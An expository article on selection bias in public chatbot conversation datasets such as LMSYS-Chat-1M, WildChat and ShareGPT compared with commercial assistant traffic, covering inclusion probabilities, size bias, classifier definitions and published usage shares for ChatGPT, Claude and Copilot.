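# Selection bias in public chatbot conversation datasets compared with commercial assistant traffic

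## What chat logs are used for and what selection bias means

A chat log is a stored record of conversations between users and a chatbot. Researchers have published several large ones, and much of what people outside the AI companies know about chatbot use comes from three of them: LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and ShareGPT. Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude receive far more conversations, but these stay mostly private. The people in the public logs had particular reasons for being there, so their mix of questions differs from the mix in commercial traffic. Treating the logs as representative of that traffic leads to an error that statisticians call selection bias.

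The error matters in practice when someone uses a log to plan labelling, in which people judge prompts or answers, for example for truth, quality or harm, to train or test a model. People can label only a tiny fraction of what users type. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A thousand labellers who each judged 500 messages a day would get through about one message in 5,000. Someone therefore has to set labelling priorities by dividing a limited budget among kinds of question.

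A company can study its own traffic, even if only with software. For OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, automated tools sorted the messages and the researchers did not read them. Outsiders have no such access. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) attribute vendors' reluctance to release conversations to competitive concerns and the proprietary nature of the data. They add that running a chatbot service costs more than most institutions can pay. Nearly everyone else gets their data from the few groups that paid to run a service or found conversations that were already public.

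LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations with 25 language models. Zheng and colleagues collected the conversations from April to August 2023 on a free website. Part of the site was an arena, where visitors chatted with two models side by side and could vote for the better answer.

The WildChat dataset contains 1,039,785 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *WildChat*, 2024). Users got free access in return for agreeing to let their conversations be published. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, includes conversations up to July 2025.

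ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to make public. The version that Zhao and colleagues counted contains 94,145 conversations. The dataset's best-known use was to train Vicuna, an open chatbot.

The simplest way to turn these logs into labelled data is to sample conversations at random. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, drops immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and takes 100,000 of the rest at random for annotation. A random sample has roughly the same mix of conversations as the set it is drawn from, so if a quarter of the remaining conversations concern coding, about a quarter of the annotated ones will too.

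Quotas reduce the effect of who visited a site on the data drawn from its log, but they don't remove it. To train a model that detects harmful content, Zheng and colleagues took the top 1,000 messages that an automatic moderation classifier had flagged as possibly harmful in each of five categories, plus 1,000 ordinary ones. This fixed the number of violent messages, but the kinds of violent message still depended on who had visited the site. Test sets also come from these logs. Zhao and colleagues set aside 14,743 WildChat conversations for WildBench, a benchmark of user tasks, and Arena-Hard-200 consists of 200 difficult prompts from the LMSYS log.

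### Target traffic and inclusion probability

Survey statisticians begin by defining a target population, which Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines as "the set of units about which information is wanted". The counterpart for chat logs is the target traffic, meaning the conversations a researcher wants a dataset to represent, specified by product, period and unit. An example is "all conversations with the consumer version of ChatGPT in June 2025". "How people use AI" is too vague to be a target traffic because it doesn't specify which conversations to include.

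A dataset has overcoverage when it includes conversations that are not in the target traffic, such as a 2023 exchange with Vicuna in a log meant to represent ChatGPT in 2025. It can also have undercoverage, which means it lacks kinds of conversation that the target traffic contains. For example, a site that accepts only text will have no questions about uploaded photographs, however many visitors it gets.

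The inclusion probability is the chance that a given conversation in the target traffic ends up in the dataset. In a designed survey, the statistician sets these probabilities in advance, but for a chat log nobody set them and they are unknown. When inclusion probabilities are unequal, units with larger ones tend to be overrepresented in the unweighted sample (*Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, 2026).

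The term "inclusion probability" applies literally to ShareGPT, because every ChatGPT conversation had some chance that its owner would post it. It applies more loosely to the LMSYS and WildChat logs. Conversations on those sites never passed through ChatGPT's own app, so if the target is ChatGPT traffic, both logs are strictly all overcoverage. A researcher who uses WildChat as a stand-in for ChatGPT is treating it as if it were a sample. The arithmetic is the same, but the inclusion probability is then a rate, the number of conversations of a given kind in the log divided by the number of that kind in the target traffic.

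Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance of entering a dataset depends on the thing being measured. Write $p_k$ for the share of category $k$ in the target traffic, $\pi_k$ for the average inclusion probability of its conversations, and $q_k$ for its share in the dataset. Then, in expectation,

$$q_k = \frac{p_k\,\pi_k}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi_j}.$$

A category's share in the log is proportional to its true share times its inclusion probability. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) use Bayes' rule to derive the same relation in reverse, from the biased sample to the true distribution. They have to assume that every kind of item has some chance of being included. If a category has no chance of being included, its true share can't be calculated from the log.

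Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations, of which 10% are about coding and 90% are everyday questions. If 3% of the coding conversations enter a log but only 1% of the everyday ones do, the log will contain 30 coding conversations and 90 everyday ones, making coding 25% of the log. Someone who allocated a labelling budget in proportion to the log would give coding two and a half times its share of the traffic.

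Only the ratio between the two chances matters here. With chances of 30% and 10%, the log would be ten times as large, but coding would still make up 25% of it. A given ratio increases the share of a rare category proportionally more than that of a common one. With a threefold advantage, a category with 1% of the traffic rises to about 2.9% of the log, nearly triple, while one with 50% rises to 75%.

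Using the formula in reverse, to estimate traffic from a log, is harder. A log would be 25% coding if coding made up 10% of traffic and was three times as likely as other conversations to enter the log. It would also be 25% coding if coding made up 25% of traffic and was equally likely to enter, or 50% and a third as likely. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the log.

Selection can distort the relationships between features as well as how common each feature appears. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, point out that two features that are independent in a population become dependent in a sample if both affect what is included. Suppose half of all conversations are funny and half are useful, independently, and people post any conversation that is funny, useful or both. Every unfunny conversation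 they post is useful, but only half of the funny ones are. An analyst of the posts would find that funny conversations are less likely to be useful, even though the two qualities are unrelated in the full traffic.

### People and conversations

Selection bias in chat logs depends on which people a log includes and also on which of their conversations it includes. Suppose an accountant's employer gives her a Copilot account, and in one month she has 40 conversations there, all about spreadsheets. In the evenings she uses a free site that doesn't ask for her name, and in 10 conversations she has it write erotic stories that she wouldn't request under her own name. Spreadsheets account for 80% of her conversations that month, but for all of those in the Copilot log and none of those in the free site's log.

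A person may use both Copilot and the free site where the log is collected, choosing between them for each conversation. The probability that the log includes a given conversation of hers is the chance that she uses the free site at all, multiplied by the chance that, as one of its users, she takes that conversation there. Weighting the log until its users match Copilot's in age, country and occupation addresses only the first factor, because her demographics are the same on both services.

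In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) raise this possibility for WildChat. They suggest that users might go there to mask their activity and keep OpenAI from banning their IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection). They list this as a limitation of their data and did not measure it. On a sharing site, the second factor probably has the opposite effect. *ShareChat* (2025), which introduces a newer collection of publicly shared conversations from five assistants, notes that people likely share exchanges they consider appropriate or valuable. The accountant's stories could then be overrepresented in one public log and nearly absent from another.

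### Users, conversations and messages

Even in a complete record, the share of use that is story writing depends on whether you count users, conversations or messages. Suppose an assistant has four users. One writes stories and has 6 conversations of 10 messages each. The other three look up facts, and each has 2 conversations of 2 messages each.

| Unit | Stories | Facts | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
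| Users | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Conversations | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Messages | 60 | 12 | 83% |

All three percentages are correct. A team can reasonably count messages if it wants to catch as many bad answers as possible, or users if it wants the assistant to serve each person well. But comparing a log counted one way with commercial traffic counted another can produce a large gap even when there is no selection bias.

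Statisticians call this mechanism size bias. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) explains it with people seated at tables. If you pick a table at random, every table has the same chance of being selected, but if you pick a person at random, a table's chance grows with the number of people sitting there. In a chat dataset, the users are the tables and their conversations are the people, so a random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users.

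Mireshghallah and colleagues found that story generation was the most frequent task in a random sample of WildChat conversations. In a sample with one conversation per IP address, explanation was the most frequent. They attribute the difference to particular power users, who use the service far more often than most people. The second sample also left out conversations that opened with the same 20 characters, so some of the change may come from removing near-copies.

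The check isn't possible with every log. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed models, reports that the LMSYS-Chat-1M release has no user identifier or timestamps, so nobody can compute shares by user from it. WildChat has timestamps and hashed IP addresses, which are scrambled codes that stay the same for the same address. A hashed address is only a rough substitute for a user identifier, because households and offices share addresses, and Zhao and colleagues found that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation.

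### Sampling error, misclassification and change over time

Other errors can also make a log differ from commercial traffic, and they need different remedies. One is sampling error, the chance variation in which conversations end up in a sample. Spirtes and colleagues distinguish it from selection bias by noting that larger samples tend to correct sampling error but not selection bias. In the coding example, a log of a million independent conversations would put coding at 25% with a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, but that figure would still be 15 points too high. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the commercial traffic would usually come within two points of the true 10%.

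Something close to this happened with surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts. One that recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 gave reliable estimates. They split the error of a sample mean into three factors:

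$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the population, $n$ the size of the sample, $\sigma$ the spread of the quantity in the population, and $\rho$ the correlation between the quantity and being in the sample. In the coding example $N$ is 10,000, $n$ is 120 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, so the error of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.055. For a log of one million conversations drawn from a billion, a correlation of about 0.016 would produce the same error. When a log is a tiny fraction of the traffic, a tendency too weak to notice among individual users can therefore make an estimate badly wrong.

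Misclassification is an error in sorting conversations, so it would occur even if a dataset included every conversation. If a classifier wrongly marks 5% of non-coding conversations as coding, an assistant with 10% coding will appear to have 14.5%. Such errors are common because the categories have unclear boundaries. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) asked two people to judge whether users had completed their tasks, and the two agreed on 62% of the sample. The model that classified most of the conversations often marked one "incomplete" when the user had no concrete task and had typed only a greeting.

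Change over time is a third reason datasets can differ. Hicke and Tomlinson found that simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in Bing Copilot at the start of April 2024 to 49.2% at the end of September. Even a random sample from April, free of selection bias, would have overstated September's share by about 13 percentage points. The LMSYS conversations date from 2023, so any comparison with recent traffic partly reflects such changes.

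In practice, these errors occur together. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares ShareChat with American English conversations from WildChat-4.8M and states that its contrasts combine differences in collection, geography and model version. Matching the dates and using one classifier for both datasets reduces this confounding, though the classifier may still make more mistakes on one dataset than on the other.

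## What commercial assistant traffic looks like and how it is measured

Comparing a public log with commercial traffic requires figures for the commercial traffic. AI companies publish these as percentages, which they get by using software to label a sample of what users type. A few outside projects have also collected ChatGPT histories directly from users, which allows a partial check on the companies' figures.

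### How companies count conversations without releasing them

OpenAI samples messages from ChatGPT, removes personal details and passes each message, along with the messages before it, to a language model. The model answers fixed questions, which OpenAI printed in full in the notes to its first data release. One is whether the user's last message is likely to be part of a job, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a yes and "does ice reduce pimples?" as a no. Another is whether the user wants information (asking), wants something produced (doing) or wants neither (expressing). A third is which capability the user wants, from a list of about two dozen that includes translation, tutoring and computer programming.

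OpenAI groups the capabilities into seven topics, whose names can be misleading. "Practical guidance" includes tutoring, brainstorming and questions about health and fitness as well as how-to advice. Recipes and shopping count as "seeking information", and translation counts as "writing". The list has no label for politics, religion or law.

Before release, OpenAI adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out much about any single message from the tables. This technique, differential privacy, sets the amount of noise by how much one message could change the tables. In the first release a message could fall into at most one cell in each of 21 tables, with a weight of at most 1.5, so its largest possible effect on all the tables together was

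$$\Delta = \sqrt{21 \times 1.5^2} \approx 6.87.$$

Noise of that size barely changes a global share computed from 100,000 messages, but it matters more for small cells, such as one topic in one US state.

A fixed list of labels makes months comparable, but it misses uses that nobody thought to list. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) write in *How People Use ChatGPT* that Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead discovers topics from the bottom up. They built their own bottom-up pipeline for ChatGPT histories that users had given them. Software turned each conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations had similar numbers, and grouped the lists into 500 narrow clusters. It then merged the clusters into roughly 50 topics per country. One language model drafted names for the topics, another evaluated the names, and the researchers reviewed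 them.

With either method, outsiders depend on what the company decides to look for. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the analyses labs publish often answer the labs' own questions. It describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the totals without seeing any chats.

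### ChatGPT's consumer traffic since 2024

OpenAI's September 2025 usage study drew on 1.5 million conversations from consumer plans. Its message sample ran from May 2024 to June 2025. Sherwood News reported that the sample came from logged-in adults who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. OpenAI classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing.

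OpenAI now publishes Signals, a regularly updated series that uses the same prompts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 data files and reported the following shares.

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
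|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Each month's figures come from a million messages, so the sampling error on a share of 28% is about 0.1 percentage points. The media figure is consistent with OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which reported that the share was 7.8% in the second quarter of 2026 and rising. Together, the four topics in the table fell from 75.7% of messages in July 2024 to 62.9% in September 2026. The largest gain was therefore in the topics the table omits, which are seeking information, self-expression and a residual category.

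The 4.6% sometimes quoted as the share of coding also includes mathematical calculation and data analysis, so coding alone must be lower. Signals leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so some of the fall may come from programmers moving there rather than no longer using OpenAI's models. OpenAI warns that the data likely underrepresent business and technical uses.

Work messages can also grow in number while their share falls. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, work messages more than tripled between June 2024 and July 2025, but non-work messages grew about eightfold, so work fell from about half of all messages to 27%. The share is enough for a team labeling a fixed number of messages, but estimating how many people could receive a bad answer at work also requires the volume.

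The current series is not directly comparable with the 2025 study. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, notes that OpenAI raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million for the October release and restated earlier months. The 2025 study had put non-work messages at 53% in June 2024 and above 70% a year later. The restated series starts at 48.4% in July 2024 and reaches 67.8% in September 2026, so the share of work messages fell by more than 19 points, to 32.2%. Comparing that last figure with the share of under 30% at the end of the 2025 study would wrongly suggest that work use had grown.

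The samples are too large for sampling error to explain the difference between 53% in June 2024 and 48.4% in July 2024. A real change within one month could explain part of it, but a change in how OpenAI samples or classifies messages seems more likely. Either way, only figures from the same release can show a trend.

Part of the shift since 2024 comes from a change in who uses ChatGPT. Rijo reports that, excluding users whose names don't clearly indicate a gender, users with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, and the share from people aged 65 and over tripled, to 2.7%.

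People also change what they ask as they get used to the product. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 long-standing users with their last three, a median of 20 months apart. The proportion of conversations in which users mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, and rose for 81% of users. A chat log can therefore go out of date even if the people in it remain typical of the assistant's users.

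### Claude, Copilot and workplace accounts

ChatGPT's consumer plans are only one part of commercial traffic, and Claude's traffic is much more technical. The Decoder reported that coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier, so its use had become less concentrated. Anthropic (2026) found in the March edition of its Economic Index that personal use of Claude.ai had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations since November 2025, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%.

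Those comparisons rest on two week-long samples. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled continuously and found that use varied with the time of day, the day of the week and the date. The personal share of conversations with Claude's chat app and with Cowork, a Claude product for longer tasks, was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, which works out at roughly 39% for a whole week. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The mix of conversations in a target traffic therefore depends on whether a researcher defines it as Claude conversations in April or in May.

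The choice of product also affects measurement. People use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write ordinary text as well as code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has one human prompt. Counting user messages would therefore give each post written in chat or Cowork about 13 times the weight of one written in Claude Code.

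Workplace accounts differ again. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version employers buy and administer. They took 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, each six months after it adopted the product, and used software to sort them into 60 kinds of task. More than half of weekly active users did some documentation or technical writing with it, and nearly half did work classified as "technical digital work".

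These are percentages of people, and one person can count under several tasks. When Chatterji and colleagues counted messages instead, documentation, technical digital work and drafting messages made up large shares of the total. Many workers asked legal questions or did market research, but these tasks accounted for relatively few messages. Industries also differed less when compared by messages than by people. Financial and tax tasks, for example, were far more common among users in finance and insurance than elsewhere, but most messages in every industry were for the same few kinds of task.

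Enterprise use of the product, measured by the amount of text it generated, also rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly half of the growth came from organisations that were already customers. Among US public companies, adopters tended to be larger, with a median of 2,934 employees compared with 424 for non-adopters. Within adopting firms, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user, so a sample of messages over-represents junior staff.

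Use of Microsoft's assistants also varies by product. Simple factual lookups were common in Hicke and Tomlinson's Bing Copilot data. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Counts and colleagues that used records from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace product, to show how the mix of tasks varies across occupations and industries. A log that closely resembled one product's traffic could still represent the other's poorly.

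### Two checks from outside the companies

Outsiders can test the published figures by collecting conversations from users instead of from the company. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations between July 2025 and June 2026. The researchers analysed 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults in this group. A language model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects based on the user's messages. Health and medicine was the most common main subject, at 10.2%, ahead of work and of making images.

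The panel is opt-in, and people who agree to let a university collect their chats for a year may differ from people who would refuse. The panel's size doesn't remove that difference, just as the size of the Facebook vaccination survey didn't remove the difference between people who responded and people who didn't.

The Rutgers subjects don't correspond to OpenAI's seven topics, so their shares can't be compared directly. In both, though, everyday personal questions are a large part of what people bring to ChatGPT. The Rutgers data also show a strong seasonal pattern, with schoolwork questions rising in late August, dropping by half over the winter break and declining in the summer. The drop in Claude's coursework share may therefore partly reflect the season, since it compares one week in November with one in February.

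Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used data donation, in which users give researchers an export of their full chat history. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site where people do small online jobs for pay, and paid them to take part. A script on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The histories contain 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

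This sample represents ChatGPT's users worldwide poorly. Two thirds of the participants are men, and the median age ranges from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Many are college students, and a smaller share hold salaried office jobs than in the general adult population. Even so, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe the mix of topics as close to the global mix OpenAI reported. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of the donated conversations and seeking information 22.0%, both within one percentage point of the shares in OpenAI's 2025 study. Writing made up 21.5% and technical help 8.5%.

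The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The share for writing is almost seven points below the one in the 2025 study but matches OpenAI's figure for September 2026 almost exactly. The donated histories span more than three years, during which OpenAI's shares changed considerably, so a reader can usually find a month that matches. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also labelled whole conversations, while OpenAI labels messages. They used OpenAI's category definitions and one of its models, so both sets of figures probably share some classification errors, which would make them look more alike.

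The agreement on topics also didn't extend to the purpose of the conversations. Work accounted for 18.5% of the Indian conversations, compared with 27% in OpenAI's global figures. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to a young sample with many students. They also used a different prompt for this question, which separates coursework from work. A match on topics therefore doesn't show that a sample is representative of commercial traffic in general.

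*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a smaller study, found change in the same direction. It uses 825,000 interactions that 300 people obtained under European data-protection law and donated. These people also used ChatGPT for a wider range of purposes over time, with substantial growth in questions about health and mental health.

### Who the published figures leave out

The companies' own figures are also selective. Signals covers only accounts with a declared age of at least 18. Rijo reports that it excludes business accounts, Codex, and users who deleted their accounts or opted out of having their data used for training. It also excludes education products, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) states that the data therefore understate total use at work and in education. Conversations in the excluded groups have an inclusion probability of zero, so reweighting the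 Signals tables cannot recover them.

Omitting messages is an error only if they belong to the target traffic. A team that labels answers from the consumer app doesn't need Enterprise messages, and including them would be overcoverage. But it would want messages from people who opted out, because they use the same app and can receive the same bad answers.

Simple arithmetic puts limits on the damage. Suppose the omitted conversations make up a fraction $f$ of the target traffic and a topic has the share $p$ in the rest. Its true share must then lie between

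$$(1-f)\,p \quad\text{and}\quad (1-f)\,p + f.$$

If people who opted out or deleted their accounts produced 10% of consumer traffic, the true share of practical guidance in September 2026 would be between 25.3% and 35.3%. It would be at the low end only if those people never asked for guidance, and at the high end only if they asked for nothing else, so the real error for a large topic is probably small.

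Omitted messages can proportionally distort the measured shares of rare topics more. If a sensitive subject made up 2% of the messages OpenAI samples but 10% of the messages it omits, the true share would be 2.8%, or 40% higher than the published share. Such an underestimate is plausible because people with something private to discuss have an obvious reason to opt out. Researchers can't test this with Signals because it contains no data from people who opted out.

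Donated histories avoid the company's exclusions but add others. An export presumably lacks whatever its owner deleted beforehand, and the owner must be willing to share the rest. Among the Clickworker participants, the mean number of conversations was 162 and the median was 60, so a minority of heavy users supplied most of the data. Donation also reaches only ChatGPT users, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that their data miss people who encounter AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Google's Gemini.

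### How the classifier's question changes the answer

Even with a perfect sample, a topic's measured share depends on the classification rules. The main Rutgers analysis assigns each conversation one main subject, and health accounts for 10.2%. In another report from the same project, the share was 22% because a classifier checked every conversation for health content and counted emotional support as health.

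The wider definition explains only part of the difference. Emotional support makes up 20% of the health conversations in the second count, or about 4.4% of all conversations. Without it, the share would be 17.6%. The other 7.4 points of the difference probably come mostly from conversations that involve health but are mainly about something else, such as an email to a manager about sick leave. Rutgers University also reports that 49% of the people in the study had at least one conversation with health as its main or a secondary subject. All three figures can be right, since they measure different things.

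OpenAI's seven topics don't show how common health questions are. Health and fitness advice falls under practical guidance, but a question about symptoms may count as seeking information, a category that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say also covers celebrity trivia and legal clarifications. In their own bottom-up analysis, the largest health cluster held 9.2% of Brazilian conversations, and the broader health theme, which combines related clusters, held 17.3%.

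Coding figures for Claude show a similar gap. The 35% from February 2026 is the share of use that the classifier labeled as coding. In the June report, Anthropic sorted chat and Cowork conversations by what Claude produced, and code and technical work made up about a sixth. The different periods and products may explain some of the gap, but the sorting method may also contribute. If a programmer asks why a function fails and Claude explains it, the June method could count that conversation as an explanation, the most common output at 17%.

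"Work" can likewise be a subject or a purpose. In the Rutgers data, work questions peak in mid-morning at about one in nine conversations, while OpenAI classes almost a third of consumer messages as work-related. The Rutgers panel is American and OpenAI's sample is global, but the difference in definitions probably matters more. Someone who translates a contract for a client is working, but a classifier limited to one subject could well label the conversation as translation or law.

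Small changes to a category's definition can also affect its measured share. OpenAI's label "expressing" covers any message that asks neither for information nor for a task. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella redefined it as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and put whatever was left in a separate category. By the end of their data, expressing made up roughly a fifth of conversations in each country, compared with 11% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study. When one of the two researchers read 100 of these conversations per country, nearly all also contained a request for information, advice or a task. Most would not have counted as expressing under a rule that excluded conversations containing any request.

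A comparison between a public log and commercial traffic is meaningful only if both were labelled with the same question and the same kind of classifier. OpenAI's published prompts make this feasible for outsiders. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella ran them on the donated histories and checked the labels against human judgements, but to limit the cost they gave the topic classifier only the first five exchanges of each conversation and assigned one topic to the whole. Anyone doing the same with WildChat would need to relabel individual messages, or find traffic figures that count conversations, before comparing the shares.

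## How people come to be in each public dataset

Running the same classifier on a public log and on commercial traffic removes one source of difference between their results. Much of the remaining difference depends on how the conversations got into the log. WildChat's users agreed to let researchers publish what they typed in exchange for free use of a chatbot. Most people in LMSYS-Chat-1M came to try new models, according to its creators. ShareGPT and ShareChat contain conversations that people had with ordinary assistants and later chose to publish.

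### Free access in return for data

In April 2023 Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. They hosted both on Hugging Face Spaces, where developers post demonstrations of AI models, under the names "ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT4". Someone looking for a way to use GPT-4 could come across them there. Links also circulated on several Reddit forums, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the conversation log may overrepresent their members.

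Visitors to the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chatbots paid nothing and needed no account. At the time, OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 free to anyone who registered for ChatGPT and charged $20 a month for GPT-4. All visitors therefore avoided registering, and those who used the GPT-4 chatbot also avoided the subscription fee.

Visitors had to agree to two screens before they could use the chatbot. Under the terms on the first, the team could collect what visitors typed, the answers, and technical details of their device and connection. It could use this data to do research, improve the service or develop products, share it with third parties, and keep it for as long as necessary. The second screen, a pop-up, asked visitors to confirm that their data "may be published or shared".

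A lawyer who wanted to summarise a client's contract had good reason to leave at that point. WildChat therefore probably contains fewer confidential work documents than ChatGPT's own traffic, but the log doesn't show how many people left, because the conversations begin only after the second click. Some visitors typed personal details despite the warning. Zhao and colleagues used software to search for names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links in ten languages and remove them, leaving the rest of the conversation in place. They also looked up the country and state of each IP address before replacing it with a hashed code.

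Zhao and colleagues held back 1.4% of their collected conversations for use in the WildBench benchmark. Their totals imply that these conversations averaged 5.0 rounds of question and answer, compared with 2.5 in the published log. Because so few were held back, the collection's overall mix hardly changed.

The first release covers conversations up to the end of April 2024, from 204,736 IP addresses, or about five conversations per address. The offer would have appealed to people who couldn't pay for GPT-4, people who couldn't register with OpenAI, and people who preferred not to. The choice of model gives some idea of how much each reason mattered. About 24% of conversations were with GPT-4, though the team suspended access to it from July to October 2023 for lack of budget. The other 76% were with GPT-3.5, which anyone able to register could have used free on ChatGPT. Some of those visitors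 may have come for GPT-4 and found it suspended. Most of the rest can't have come because of the price of a subscription, which leaves convenience or being unable or unwilling to register.

Some visitors had no way to register with OpenAI, which did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong. Those places accounted for 30% of the log's IP addresses. Other visitors may have valued the anonymity. Zhao and colleagues suggest it attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration, and they link this to the large amount of flagged content in the log. The consent screens included no question about why visitors had come, so the size of each group is unknown.

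Zhao and colleagues believe most of their users were likely associated with the IT community, since Hugging Face is a site for developers, so they expected many coding questions. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) goes further on its project page, describing the visitors as mostly developers or people connected to the IT sector.

The conversations don't fit this description well. When Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on a sample of 1,000 conversations, it put 6.7% of the English ones under coding and 61.9% under "assisting or creative writing". *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English WildChat conversations involved generating fiction. But developers write stories too, and the paper also found that power users dominate the fiction, so a fairly small group could account for much of it.

 

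Even so, the "IT community" label is inferred from where the chatbots were hosted. A labelling team that relied on it would expect far more code than the log contains.

The setting also affected what people asked. Some visitors asked the GPT-4 chatbot which version it was, and it sometimes answered that it was GPT-3. Ai2 explains on the project page that OpenAI's own website probably gave the model hidden instructions that included its version, while the free service gave it none. Someone who doubts that a stranger is really giving away GPT-4 has much more reason to ask this question than a paying ChatGPT subscriber does.

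Collection continued after April 2024, and the version of WildChat-4.8M that *ShareChat* describes has 3,199,860 conversations from 1,833,730 users. This open version appears to leave out conversations flagged as toxic, which probably explains why it has fewer than the 4.8 million in the name. Its users averaged fewer than two conversations each, compared with about five per address in the first release. The average conversation shrank from 2.5 rounds to 1.6, while the average user message grew from about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to nearly 2,000. An influx of one-time visitors would explain the first two changes, and scripts sending long texts from changing addresses could explain all three. Either way, findings about the people in the first release may not hold for the later one.

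### Trying out new models

Zheng and colleagues had a harder time attracting visitors, because most of the models they offered for free were worse than ChatGPT. They write that people have little incentive to talk to open models, whose weights anyone can download, when commercial models perform better. In 2023, someone who just needed a letter written could get a better one from ChatGPT, so the site had to offer something other than good answers.

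Visitors to the site could try Vicuna, the team's own new model, and set models against each other in the arena. Zheng and colleagues describe the arena as "gamified", and they regularly published leaderboards of popular models to keep people interested. Someone who followed AI news could read that a new model had topped the ranking and visit the site to check whether they agreed.

Visitors could chat without paying or registering, but they had to accept terms of use that let the team release their conversations. People often accept such terms without reading them, so this step probably turned away fewer people with private material than WildChat's separate pop-up did.

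Visitors to the site could talk to a single model, to two anonymous models that the site picked at random, or to two models they chose themselves. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes conversations from all three modes, and each record lists only one model, so a prompt typed in either two-model mode presumably appears twice, once with each answer. If visitors typed 20% of their prompts in those two modes, those prompts would make up a third of the records.

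Users talked to Vicuna-13B in 490,712 of the million conversations. Vicuna was the site's default, so many visitors may not have chosen it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 together account for 14,882 conversations, or 1.5%. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts are still valuable because researchers can have a better model answer them. This works for opening messages but less well for follow-ups, which make up about half of the user messages, because a follow-up often responds to something Vicuna got wrong. For example, "No, I meant the other Paris" makes no sense if the better model's answer was already about the right Paris.

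What people asked for also varied with the model they talked to. Classifiers flagged user messages in 22.8% of conversations with the larger Vicuna-33B and 3.2% of those with Vicuna-13B. Visitors who sought out a particular model, or a few heavy users among them, evidently made different requests from those who took the default.

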